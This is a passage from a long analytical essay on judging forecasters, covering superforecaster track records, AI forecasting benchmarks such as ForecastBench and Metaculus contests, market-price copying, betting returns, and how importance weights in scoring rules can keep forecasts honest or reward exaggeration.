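| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the other forecasters. At 10 and 25 years, they also did much better than forecasts of no change or of the average rate, even though the average rate was based on outcomes nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over other forecasters, and errors on that subject grew two and a half times as fast as on proliferation.

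Forecasters' errors can grow over longer periods because the questions get harder, even if their skill doesn't fade. More countries acquire nuclear weapons in 25 years than in five, for example, so questions about this are harder over the longer period. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions resolved Yes within five years, and five did within 25. Someone who knew only those rates would have scored 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25, an increase in error of about 0.08. The forecasters' errors grew by about half as much, so they still knew something useful about this subject 25 years ahead.

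This is the best evidence here for trusting a near-term record, but it supports doing so only on the same subject. People who were better at judging which countries would go nuclear soon were also better at judging which would do so later. Someone who forecasts AI test scores well in 2024 may also forecast them well in 2030. Extinction is a different subject, and the border results show that expertise can improve forecasts in one part of world politics but not in another.

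Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their data support only limited conclusions. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters were nuclear experts, and the Yes outcomes came from three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The experts' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything nearer to zero than to 10% down to zero, so 0.38% and 3% would both be recorded as zero. Nearly two-thirds of all their answers were zero.

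The founders of superforecasting did not promise that tournaments could measure extreme risks. When the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors accused them of claiming this, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) denied it in *False Dichotomy Alert*.

### What will resolve in 2030

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The AI questions include when an advanced AI system first becomes publicly known, how much the United States spends on computing research, what share of its economy comes from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries are in the labour force. Others cover global temperature, hydrogen costs, carbon capture, the share of electricity from solar and wind, international health emergencies, and deaths from nuclear weapons. The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which will show whether the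 same people stay accurate over longer periods.

The labour and economic questions may reveal more about AI's effects than test scores did, since they measure changes outside the laboratory. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A Yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a No would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought No much more likely. The reader who had trusted both groups equally, and who still assumed that the group with more insight into AI progress also had more insight into its dangers, would raise their risk estimate from 1.7% to 2.7% after a Yes and lower it to 1.6% after a No.

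The forecasts of extinction itself will be no easier to judge. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the experts gave it 97%. If humanity survives until then, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by 1.03 to 1.

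## Do rankings of AI forecasting systems show which to rely on?

AI systems can answer 500 forecasting questions in a day, so luck affects their scores less. They are also cheap to consult. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a system built by FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7%. An agency could ask such a system about every rule it considers, and would probably choose the top-ranked one.

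### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which it describes as the only benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks, each system receives 500 yes-or-no questions, 250 of each of two kinds. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes both kinds.

Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates from public records of conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a 30-day period. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave each of these questions eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away. The market questions come from four forecasting sites and prediction markets, and include one about whether anyone will set foot on Mars by 2030. On the main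 "tournament" leaderboard, systems may use any tools, and they receive the site's current price or crowd forecast with each market question.

The institute averages market and dataset results separately and gives the two averages equal weight. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset forecasts, so each market question counts about nine times as much as each dataset forecast.

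Systems that entered at different times answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. For a market question it subtracts the Brier score of the market price m on the day forecasts were due:

Adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

A negative result means the forecaster beat the price. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

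The leaderboard shows the results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Perfect foresight earns 100% and a constant forecast of 50% earns 50%. For market questions, the institute first adds the average difficulty of all the questions to the adjusted score. On 11 August 2026 that average was 0.0769 and the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173, so their index was

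(1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100% = 75.6%.

In April it had been 80.3%. Their forecasts had not changed, but the average question had become harder, so index values from different dates can't be compared.

The index isn't a proper score, although its creators first said it was. On a single question, it equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The die example in the first section showed that this rule rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error after a reader pointed it out, and explained that the ranking was unaffected. A lower average Brier score always gives a higher index, so both measures put forecasters in the same order.

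### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models that search for news and break each question into smaller ones. The institute tested whether the system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters' and found a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

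These tests did not find a difference, but that does not show that there is none. The institute said that the results fitted parity better than AI superiority, and warned that they could change as more questions resolve. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Such early leads can disappear. Four Google DeepMind models were ahead on that leaderboard in March, but three had fallen behind by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

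Good Judgment, the most prominent critic of the parity claim, sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies. The institute has a stake in its benchmark's reputation. The AI start-ups also have products to sell. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government and that its customers use its forecasts for trading. The objections therefore need checking against the data.

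**The human forecasts are old.** Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving machines with forecasts people made once, in July 2024. Those 39 superforecasters worked mostly alone and had little chance to revise. About eight answered each question, whereas Good Judgment's clients normally get at least 16 superforecasters, who discuss the question and update their forecasts. A government choosing between an AI system and a team like that can't rely on the parity result.

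The age of the forecasts matters less for market questions, because the adjustment compares each forecast with the market price when it was made. The 2024 results are misleading only if prices have since become easier or harder to beat. If traders using AI have made prices more accurate, the comparison is unfair to the newer systems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results objected that a single model had to compete with the median of a group of people, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This objection applies less to Cassi, which combines several models. The institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

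**The resolved questions are mostly short-term.** A one-year forecast made in May 2026 can't count until May 2027. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026, and the institute published its claim on 16 July. If the entry made its first forecasts on 10 May, then of its dataset forecasts, only those for 7 and 30 days ahead could have counted by 16 July. The superforecasters' results included forecasts up to a year ahead. Adjusting for difficulty makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show how Cassi would do over a year.

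*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a live test, which has to wait for events to happen, can last months or longer. Testing a system on past events is quicker, but the underlying model may have been trained on text that reports the outcomes. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to avoid that problem.

### Repeating the market price

A system can do well on market questions by repeating the price it was given. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best model on these questions, did almost exactly that. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

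*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, calculates the score a system would get by submitting every market price unchanged as its forecast. In August that score was 70.9% on the Brier Index, and three-quarters of leaderboard entries scored no better. Superforecasters scored 75.6% and Cassi 76.6%. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

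Dominus also makes the stronger claim that, of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given and none did significantly better, after a correction for the number of tests. But the test used the adjusted score, which compares forecasts with the price on the due date. The price supplied with the question was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 compared with 0.0767, so some of the 442 may have done better than it. Dominus explains the difference between the two prices but still describes all 442 as having lost to the price they were shown.

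The correction is reasonable for someone searching 527 entries for a winner. Dominus reports two entries without it, because other people had already singled them out. The superforecasters beat the due-date price by 0.0173 (p = 0.017), and Cassi beat it by 0.0220 (p = 0.004). Omitting the correction is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. But Cassi was singled out for ranking first on largely the same questions, so its lead probably includes some luck.

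Leads of this size are hard to get. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a good forecaster can expect to beat a busy market's price by only 0.01 to 0.03. On ForecastBench, half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement.

Copying the market price doesn't help a decision maker who can look it up herself, and it is impossible when there is no market. An agency considering its own draft rule will rarely find a market on it. The institute's basic models scored 68.1% with market prices and 51.5% without them, hardly better than forecasting 50% every time. Those models had no access to news or other tools, so a specialised system should do better, but the tournament leaderboard doesn't show how much better it would do without the prices. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the leaderboard for models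 that don't receive prices.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market, and its explanations cited market-based forecasts. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but the Federal Reserve meets only eight times a year, so the sample is small. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's implied probability was in the low 90s. This made their Brier score better by less than 0.01.

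### Bots against people on Metaculus

Metaculus tests AI systems against people who are still forecasting, so the objection about old human forecasts doesn't apply. Its FutureEval benchmark, launched in February 2026, gives the main AI models a standard prompt and compares their forecasts with those of the Metaculus community and the site's paid professionals (Metaculus, 2026). Developers can also enter their own bots to compete for $175,000 a year in prizes. The professionals were ahead at the launch, but Metaculus projected that AI would overtake the community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

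Results from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, suggest faster progress. In September 2026 AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, and Aldous's simulations showed that the winner of a large contest is often lucky. A system from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring and was about 40th partway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

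The Cup results make it hard to argue that AI systems are still far behind good human forecasters on short-term questions, but they are poor evidence about which AI system is best.

### Accuracy and betting returns

Some researchers also measure whether a system's forecasts would make money. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built Prophet Arena, which gives every model the same news and market prices and reports Brier scores, calibration and betting returns. They described the returns across 1,367 events as promising. But Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) later reported in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that every AI agent on a leaderboard that turned forecasts into trades had lost money, even though several scored better than the market. The studies share some researchers, and one author of the second works for the research arm of the exchange Kalshi.

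Accuracy and profit can differ because profit depends on how much a system bets and on which outcomes. Suppose a system's forecast is p and the price of a $1 contract is q, and the system buys p − q contracts, or sells them if the number is negative. Ignoring fees and any effect of its trades on the price, its profit is (p − q)(y − q), and

2(p − q)(y − q) = (q − y)² − (p − y)² + (p − q)².

The first two terms on the right are the system's lead over the market on the Brier score. The last term is the square of the difference between their forecasts, which is never negative. So with bets of this size, a system that beats the market's average score is sure to make money. A system that scores worse can also make money if it disagrees with the price strongly enough. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the system's forecast is 90%. The system's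 expected Brier score is 0.33, compared with the market's 0.25, but every contract it buys for 50 cents is worth 60 cents on average.

With other betting rules, a more accurate system can lose money. Gu and colleagues describe an event with three possible outcomes, where the system bets only on the outcome for which its forecast differs most from the market's. It gives that outcome a 61% chance, but the true chance is 5% and a contract costs 10 cents, so it loses 5 cents per contract on average. It still has the better overall score because it is much closer to the truth on another outcome.

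These bets are a useful test for someone who already knows the price. If they would have made money, she could have improved her Brier score by moving her estimates slightly from the price towards the system's forecasts. A system that copies the price never places a bet, so it gives her no new information. By the same reasoning, some of the entries that Dominus found less accurate than the price may still contain information that the price lacks.

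Real profits are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, although Preseen didn't finish in the Cup's top five. FutureSearch, which came fifth, had gained 6% on $100,000 since June. Ranking the two by profit would reverse their order, but they chose their own markets and stakes, and traders who lose money get less publicity. Alexander points out that an AI system can search hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices. An agency can't choose its questions this way, because it needs a good answer to a particular one.

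### Training on a score

Developers can also use a scoring rule to train a model, so the choice of rule may affect the forecasts as well as the ranking. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one language model on 7,076 questions about news events. The model answered each question eight times, and the training made it more likely to repeat the reasoning behind answers that scored above the average of the eight. Only the scoring rule differed between copies. They then tested all the copies on 965 other questions:

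| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| More weight on low thresholds | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| More weight on thresholds near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The last column shows the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Training on any of the rules improved all three measures.

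The Brier and log versions had almost the same Brier score but made different kinds of errors. Turtel and colleagues estimate that the Brier version improved mainly by using more relevant information, while a large part of the log version's improvement came from less random variation between forecasts. An agency that acts on a single forecast would benefit from the log version's greater consistency. An agency that averages many forecasts of the same question can remove much of the random variation itself, so it may prefer the Brier version.

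These differences need confirmation because most of the comparison used one training run per rule. The researchers repeated the Brier and log training with three random seeds. Small differences in overall score changed, but the contrast between information and random variation remained. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the questions.

Under the rule that favours low thresholds, the weighted average threshold is 20%, the same as the agency's threshold in earlier sections. We can't tell from the overall scores whether the version that used this rule would have saved the agency money. The scoring gave all the versions little reward for learning about very small risks, because the researchers treated every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, so a forecast of one in 100,000 got the same score as a forecast of one in 1,000.

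### Generating better questions

Benchmarks built from statistics and market questions cover a narrow range of subjects, so FutureSearch had AI agents write questions from news articles and company forecasts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes how the agents drafted 14,073 questions, checked them for ambiguity and difficulty, and kept 1,499. Other agents later looked up the answers. A human expert who checked 100 of them found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have cancelled. From the full check, FutureSearch estimates that about 4% of its questions needed cancelling, compared with 8% on Metaculus.

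Stronger models scored better on the questions than weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, where lower is better. Always forecasting 29%, the share of questions that resolved Yes, would have scored 0.206. On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when agents first researched three to five smaller questions about each. There is about a one in 18 chance that this improvement was luck.

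Greater variety didn't make the questions more useful for decisions about AI. FutureSearch's main aims included writing questions that would resolve soon and whose answers weren't nearly certain, which tends to exclude long-term risks and rare disasters. It treated relevance to decisions as a secondary aim because relevance depends on who is deciding. None of the 12 topics it identified was AI, and it left questions about AI development and the effects of policies to future work. The agents also wrote many questions about whether an institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. Almost all of these resolved No, which favors forecasters who predict no change.

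### What a high rank means for AI policy

A system near the top of these rankings is a sensible choice for questions like those in the benchmarks. Some AI policy questions are like this, such as whether a legislature will pass a particular bill by December. But the agency deciding on a filter needs to know how likely an attack would be with and without the filter. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to believed the systems were improving but still behind the best superforecasters.

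Rankings also can't reveal an error that all the forecasters share. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, which he counts as a failure. Some experts told him that these failures may be one large error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together. Either way, a system could rank first on questions about AI and still underestimate the risks.

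Even the best systems' forecasts can differ enough to change a decision while barely affecting their scores. Alexander asked two of these systems for the chance that the United States and China would agree on a treaty to slow AI, with checks on data centres to enforce it. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. A donor who would support a campaign for the treaty only if the treaty's chance were above 1.5% would support it based on Preseen's forecast but not on FutureSearch's. If no treaty follows, the two systems' Brier scores on the question will differ by 0.0004.

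## Can important questions count for more without giving forecasters a reason to misreport?

An organiser who wants questions about attacks to count for more than questions about product launches can multiply each question's score by an importance weight before adding up the scores. This gives forecasters no reason to misreport if the organiser sets every weight before forecasting starts and keeps it the same regardless of the forecasts and outcomes. Weights that depend on the outcome reward misreporting, and organisers can introduce them without noticing.

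### Weights fixed in advance

Give question i a weight wᵢ above zero. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability qᵢ and reports pᵢ. Under the Brier score, she expects a weighted total of

Σ wᵢ [(pᵢ − qᵢ)² + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)].

Her reports affect only the squared gaps. Since every weight is positive, the total is lowest when pᵢ = qᵢ on every question. The same holds for any proper score, because multiplying a penalty by a positive constant doesn't change which report makes it smallest. It also holds when the events are related, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. If a question has zero weight, she has no reason to misreport or to think about it.

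Recall the tournament with 95 routine questions and five decisive ones about attacks on hospitals, in which A had the better average and B would have saved the agency 10. A's Brier scores on the routine questions add up to 2.128 less than B's, and B's on the decisive questions add up to 1.7405 less than A's. B therefore moves ahead once each decisive question has a weight of more than

2.128 / 1.7405 = 1.22.

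For the log score, the corresponding figure is 14.48 / 10.47, or 1.38. The table shows the weighted averages for several weights. Its last column measures how much the result depends on luck, as explained below.

| Weight of each decisive question | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | A's log score | B's log score | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.148 | 0.188 | 100 |
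| 1.4 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.199 | 0.198 | 99 |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.068 | 0.584 | 0.269 | 65 |
| 20 | 0.302 | 0.134 | 1.424 | 0.424 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.494 | 0.205 | 2.327 | 0.592 | 7 |

Such a small weight is enough here only because A forecast the attacks so badly. Organisers have to choose the weight before they know how well anyone will forecast, and with a weight of 1.2, A would still have come first. An agency with no stake in product launches would give the routine questions no weight.

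Weights also affect where forecasters put their effort. If an attack question counts 20 times as much as a launch question, a contestant who wants to win will spend more of her time on attacks, which is what the agency wants.

### Weights that depend on what happens

Now suppose that a question has weight w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of

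w₁q(1 − p)² + w₀(1 − q)p².

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives her best report:

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

If she believes 5% and the weights are w₁ = 10 and w₀ = 1, her best report is 0.5 / 1.45, or 34%. This multiplies her true odds by w₁/w₀, so 1 to 19 becomes 10 to 19. Her best report is the same under any proper score, because her expected penalty is a constant times that of someone who believes 34%.

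An agency with a 20% threshold would then act on any risk that forecasters privately put above 2.4%. At that level, it spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.12. It could undo the exaggeration by dividing the reported odds by ten, but only if every forecaster had multiplied them by exactly ten. Some would report honestly and get worse scores. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% and reports 5% expects a weighted penalty of 0.454, compared with 0.328 if she reports 34%.

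Organisers are unlikely to announce weights of 10 and 1, but several reasonable-looking practices have a similar effect. One is to ask a panel to rate each question's importance after the answers are known. An attack that happened looks more important than one that didn't. If the panel gives it even twice the weight, a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% gets the best expected score by reporting 9.5%.

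Questions that close early can also have weights that depend on the outcome. In the earlier example from Sempere and Lawsen, the weights were 1 and 2/52, which is why a belief of 10% led to a report of 74%. Metaculus avoids this by fixing in advance how much weight each moment of a question's life gets.

A question's weight may depend on an event other than the one being forecast. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer will release a powerful model, and that the chance of an attack is 20% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. The honest forecast of an attack is 11%. If organisers make the question count ten times as much after a release, the report with the best expected score rises to 18%, because most of the weight falls on the cases where an attack is more likely. They can avoid this by asking two questions, one for each case, and giving each its own fixed weight.

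Keeping the weights secret can also give forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose organisers have private information about where attacks are likely and secretly give those questions more weight. Forecasters who suspect this should exaggerate the chance of an attack, since a question probably counts for more if the attack is coming. If the organisers publish the weights, forecasters can treat them as evidence and then report honestly.

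A weight that depends on a forecaster's own report is no safer. Suppose organisers give forecasts of 10% or more a weight of 10, because those risks are serious, and lower forecasts a weight of 1. Someone who believes 12% expects a penalty of 1.06 for reporting 12%, but only 0.11 for reporting 9.9%. She has a strong incentive to understate a risk as soon as she considers it serious.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters that happened

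If w₀ is zero, a forecaster is scored only when the event happens. Anyone who thinks the event is at all possible then does best by reporting 100%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) argues that the public often judges forecasters this way. A forecaster who expects this does best by always predicting disaster. Newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official.

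Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a signal, which a forecaster might see, and random noise, which accounts for two-thirds of the variation. The "perfect" forecaster sees the signal and uses it correctly. The "unconditional" forecaster ignores it and always gives the long-run distribution. The "extremist" sees the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is a gross error because the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Lower is better throughout:

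| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, highest 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. This reversal disappears when the signal is strong enough, because the perfect forecaster can then predict the extreme outcomes. The reversal is therefore a danger mainly for events that are hard to predict, which surely include attacks that use new AI models.

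The same thing happened with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models' forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. One model scored worst of the four on current-quarter inflation, but best when the researchers counted only the tenth or so of quarters with the highest inflation. The model that was best overall fell to third. On those quarters, all four models also appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

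Even a forecaster who knows every probability exactly looks bad when people examine only the disasters. In the earlier example of 100 AI models, 20 had a 30% chance of leading to an attack and 80 had a 5% chance. Six attacks would come from the first group and four from the second. The forecaster would have given those ten attacks an average probability of only 20%, so a hostile inquiry could report that she had called them unlikely.

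Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales to explain the error. An item that sold nothing one day was certainly over-forecast, because nobody can predict average sales below zero, and the best-selling items were probably under-forecast. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. If the inquiry did this, it would find nothing wrong with the perfect forecaster, because six of the 20 models given a 30% forecast led to attacks.

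That check alone would not have exposed A, who said 1% on all 100 questions. Three of the events happened, and even if A's forecasts were right, three or more would happen by luck about 8% of the time. A's failure is obvious only if you look separately at the five questions about attacks, three of which resolved Yes. It is fair to single out those five, but not just the three that resolved Yes, because anyone could have identified the five by their subject before the outcomes were known.

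Developers who train forecasting models face the same problem. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) warns that a training penalty weighted by the outcome encourages a model to shift its forecasts away from the true distribution. If a company trained an AI forecaster with extra penalties for missed disasters but no matching change for false alarms, its forecasts could shift in the same way.

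### What heavy weights make worse

Fixed weights keep the scores proper, but they can strengthen incentives from other tournament rules. If organisers rank forecasters by average score and let them skip questions, weights give forecasters more reason to skip the important ones. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.09 on 95 routine questions and knows that an attack has a 20% chance. Reporting 20% worsens her expected average by 0.0007 if the question has a weight of 1, and by 0.012 if it has a weight of 20.

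Adding up peer scores reverses this incentive. A forecaster who expects to beat the others stands to gain 20 times as much from answering a question with a weight of 20 as one with a weight of 1. Metaculus gives zero for an unanswered question, so weights on its tournaments should draw good forecasters towards the important questions. The weights also increase the reward for copying the crowd on those questions. On many tournament questions, Metaculus has hidden the community's forecast for an initial period to prevent copying.

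Any scoring that compares forecasters with one another also discourages them from sharing information. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who commented less over time, particularly in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was "better for me not to share". After the first round of a tournament about AI progress with a $50,000 prize, Metaculus began to require at least three comments from each participant. A forecaster could also enter bad forecasts from false accounts to make her own look better. Heavy weights make secrecy and sabotage most rewarding on the questions where the agency most needs good information. Organisers could avoid this by paying a group for the accuracy of its joint forecast on a fixed set of questions, since its members would then gain by helping one another.

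Heavy weights also make the ranking depend more on luck. Suppose the luck in each question's score is independent of the others and has the same variance, σ². The variance of a weighted average is then

σ² Σw² / (Σw)²,

while an ordinary average of n questions has a variance of σ²/n. A weighted tournament is therefore as reliable as an ordinary one with

(Σw)² / Σw²

questions, which statisticians call the effective number. With 95 weights of 1 and five of 20, it is 195² / 2,095, or about 18. The tournament still has 100 questions, but the five decisive ones make up just over half the total weight. If all five attacks depended on whether one criminal group got hold of one AI model, so that they either all happened or all failed to, the effective number would be less than four.

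A weight of 1.4 on the five decisive questions barely reduces the reliability of the scores, but a weight of 100 makes the scores depend mostly on those five questions. If forecasting skill is fairly general, so that people who predict launches well usually predict attacks well too, the routine questions provide useful evidence, and heavy weights throw much of it away. If the two skills are unrelated, the routine questions provide no evidence about whom to trust on attacks, and the agency has to judge from five questions whatever weights it uses. Writing more questions about attacks is better than giving extreme weights to a few. Ninety-five attack questions with a weight of 1 have the same total weight as five with a weight of 19, but the effective number of questions is 190 with the ninety-five and only 19 with the five.

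When there are prizes, the effective number of questions also affects forecasters' incentive to report honestly. A prize for coming first distorts forecasts however the questions are weighted, as an earlier section explained. Metaculus instead pays in proportion to the square of each person's total score, and describes this as "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions. The expected square of a total is its mean squared plus its variance, so forecasters can raise their expected prize by taking risks. Suppose the standard deviation of a forecaster's score on a question is five times her average lead. If we ignore the rule that a negative total wins nothing, variance adds 25% to her expected prize when 100 questions have equal weights. It adds 138% when the effective number is 18, so she has a much stronger reason to gamble.

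### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Organisers can also decide which probabilities matter most. The Brier score adds up the losses of users with every threshold from 0 to 1, and it stays proper if the organiser leaves some of those thresholds out. Suppose the agency isn't sure of its threshold but knows that it lies between 15% and 25%. Adding up the losses over that band alone gives a simple rule: count every forecast below 15% as 15% and every forecast above 25% as 25%, then calculate the Brier score as usual. (Strictly, the two differ by an amount that depends only on the outcome, so it is the same for everyone.)

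Under this rule B beats A without any question weights. B's 15% forecasts on the routine questions now score no worse than A's 1% forecasts, because no user in the band would act on either. Leaving out the part that is the same for everyone, A's total is 0.48, all of it from the three attacks, and B's is 0.08. But if the band runs from 10% to 30%, some users would act on B's routine forecasts, and A wins, with a total of 0.96 against B's 1.35. The decisive questions would then need a weight of about 1.5 for B to overtake A.

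The rule gives nobody a reason to misreport, but a forecaster who believes 1% would score the same by saying 12%. An organiser who also wants careful answers outside the band can add the ordinary Brier score with a small weight, since a sum of proper scores is proper.

Many important questions ask how much, not whether. For these, an organiser can ask each forecaster for a full probability distribution, for example of the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks next year. The usual proper score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score. It treats the distribution as answers to a whole series of yes-or-no questions, "Will the damage be z or less?", and adds up the Brier scores for every amount z:

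∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the probability the forecaster gave to damage of z or less, y is the actual damage, and the term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the damage was z or less and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, multiply the part for each amount by a weight w(z):

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The thresholds in this formula are amounts of damage, not probabilities at which someone acts. An organiser who cares only about the worst attacks could set w(z) to 1 for amounts above $1 billion and 0 below. The score is proper for the same reason as a tournament with fixed weights. Each amount is a separate question with a weight chosen in advance, scored whether or not the damage reaches it. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance to damage above $5 billion is still penalised in a year when no attack occurs.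 When Lerch and colleagues applied this score to their simulated forecasters, the perfect one came first again and the extremist last. On the inflation data, the model that was best overall returned to first place.

*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2016) discusses a similar version of the log score. It scores the forecast in full detail if the damage falls in the chosen range, and otherwise scores only the probability the forecaster gave to damage outside that range. Another version scores only the shape of the forecast within the range. Someone who gives damage above $1 billion a 1% chance can then get the same score as someone who gives it 50%, so this version is no use to an agency that wants to know how likely a disaster is.

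Researchers disagree about how much these weighted scores help. Lerch and colleagues tested whether they identify the better of two forecasts more often than unweighted scores do, and found no consistent advantage. If one of the forecasts is exactly right, statistical theory implies that a test based on the ordinary log score is close to the best possible. In one experiment, extreme outcomes were more common than either forecast implied, and the better forecast gave them more probability. As Lerch and colleagues moved the cut-off further out, the weighted scores favoured this forecast less and less often, and two of them increasingly favoured the worse one. This happened because, with only 100 observations, often none lay beyond the cut-off, and the forecast that gave extreme outcomes less probability then scored better. Gus gained in the same way by forecasting no change.

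Holzmann and Klar reply that Lerch and colleagues tested weighted scores on forecasts that were equally good outside the range of interest, so there was little to gain from ignoring that part. Weighted scores are useful when one forecaster is better on extreme outcomes and worse on ordinary ones, as B is in the running example. Simulations in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) support this. When two forecasts differed in how well they described the highest values, unweighted scores significantly favoured the better one in only about 2.5% of trials, the rate expected by chance. Weighted scores favoured it more often as the cut-off rose, although some no longer did so once too few observations lay beyond the cut-off. A proper weighted score removes the incentive to exaggerate, but there are usually too few observations of catastrophes, if any,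 to show which forecaster is better.

### Should underestimating a catastrophe cost more?

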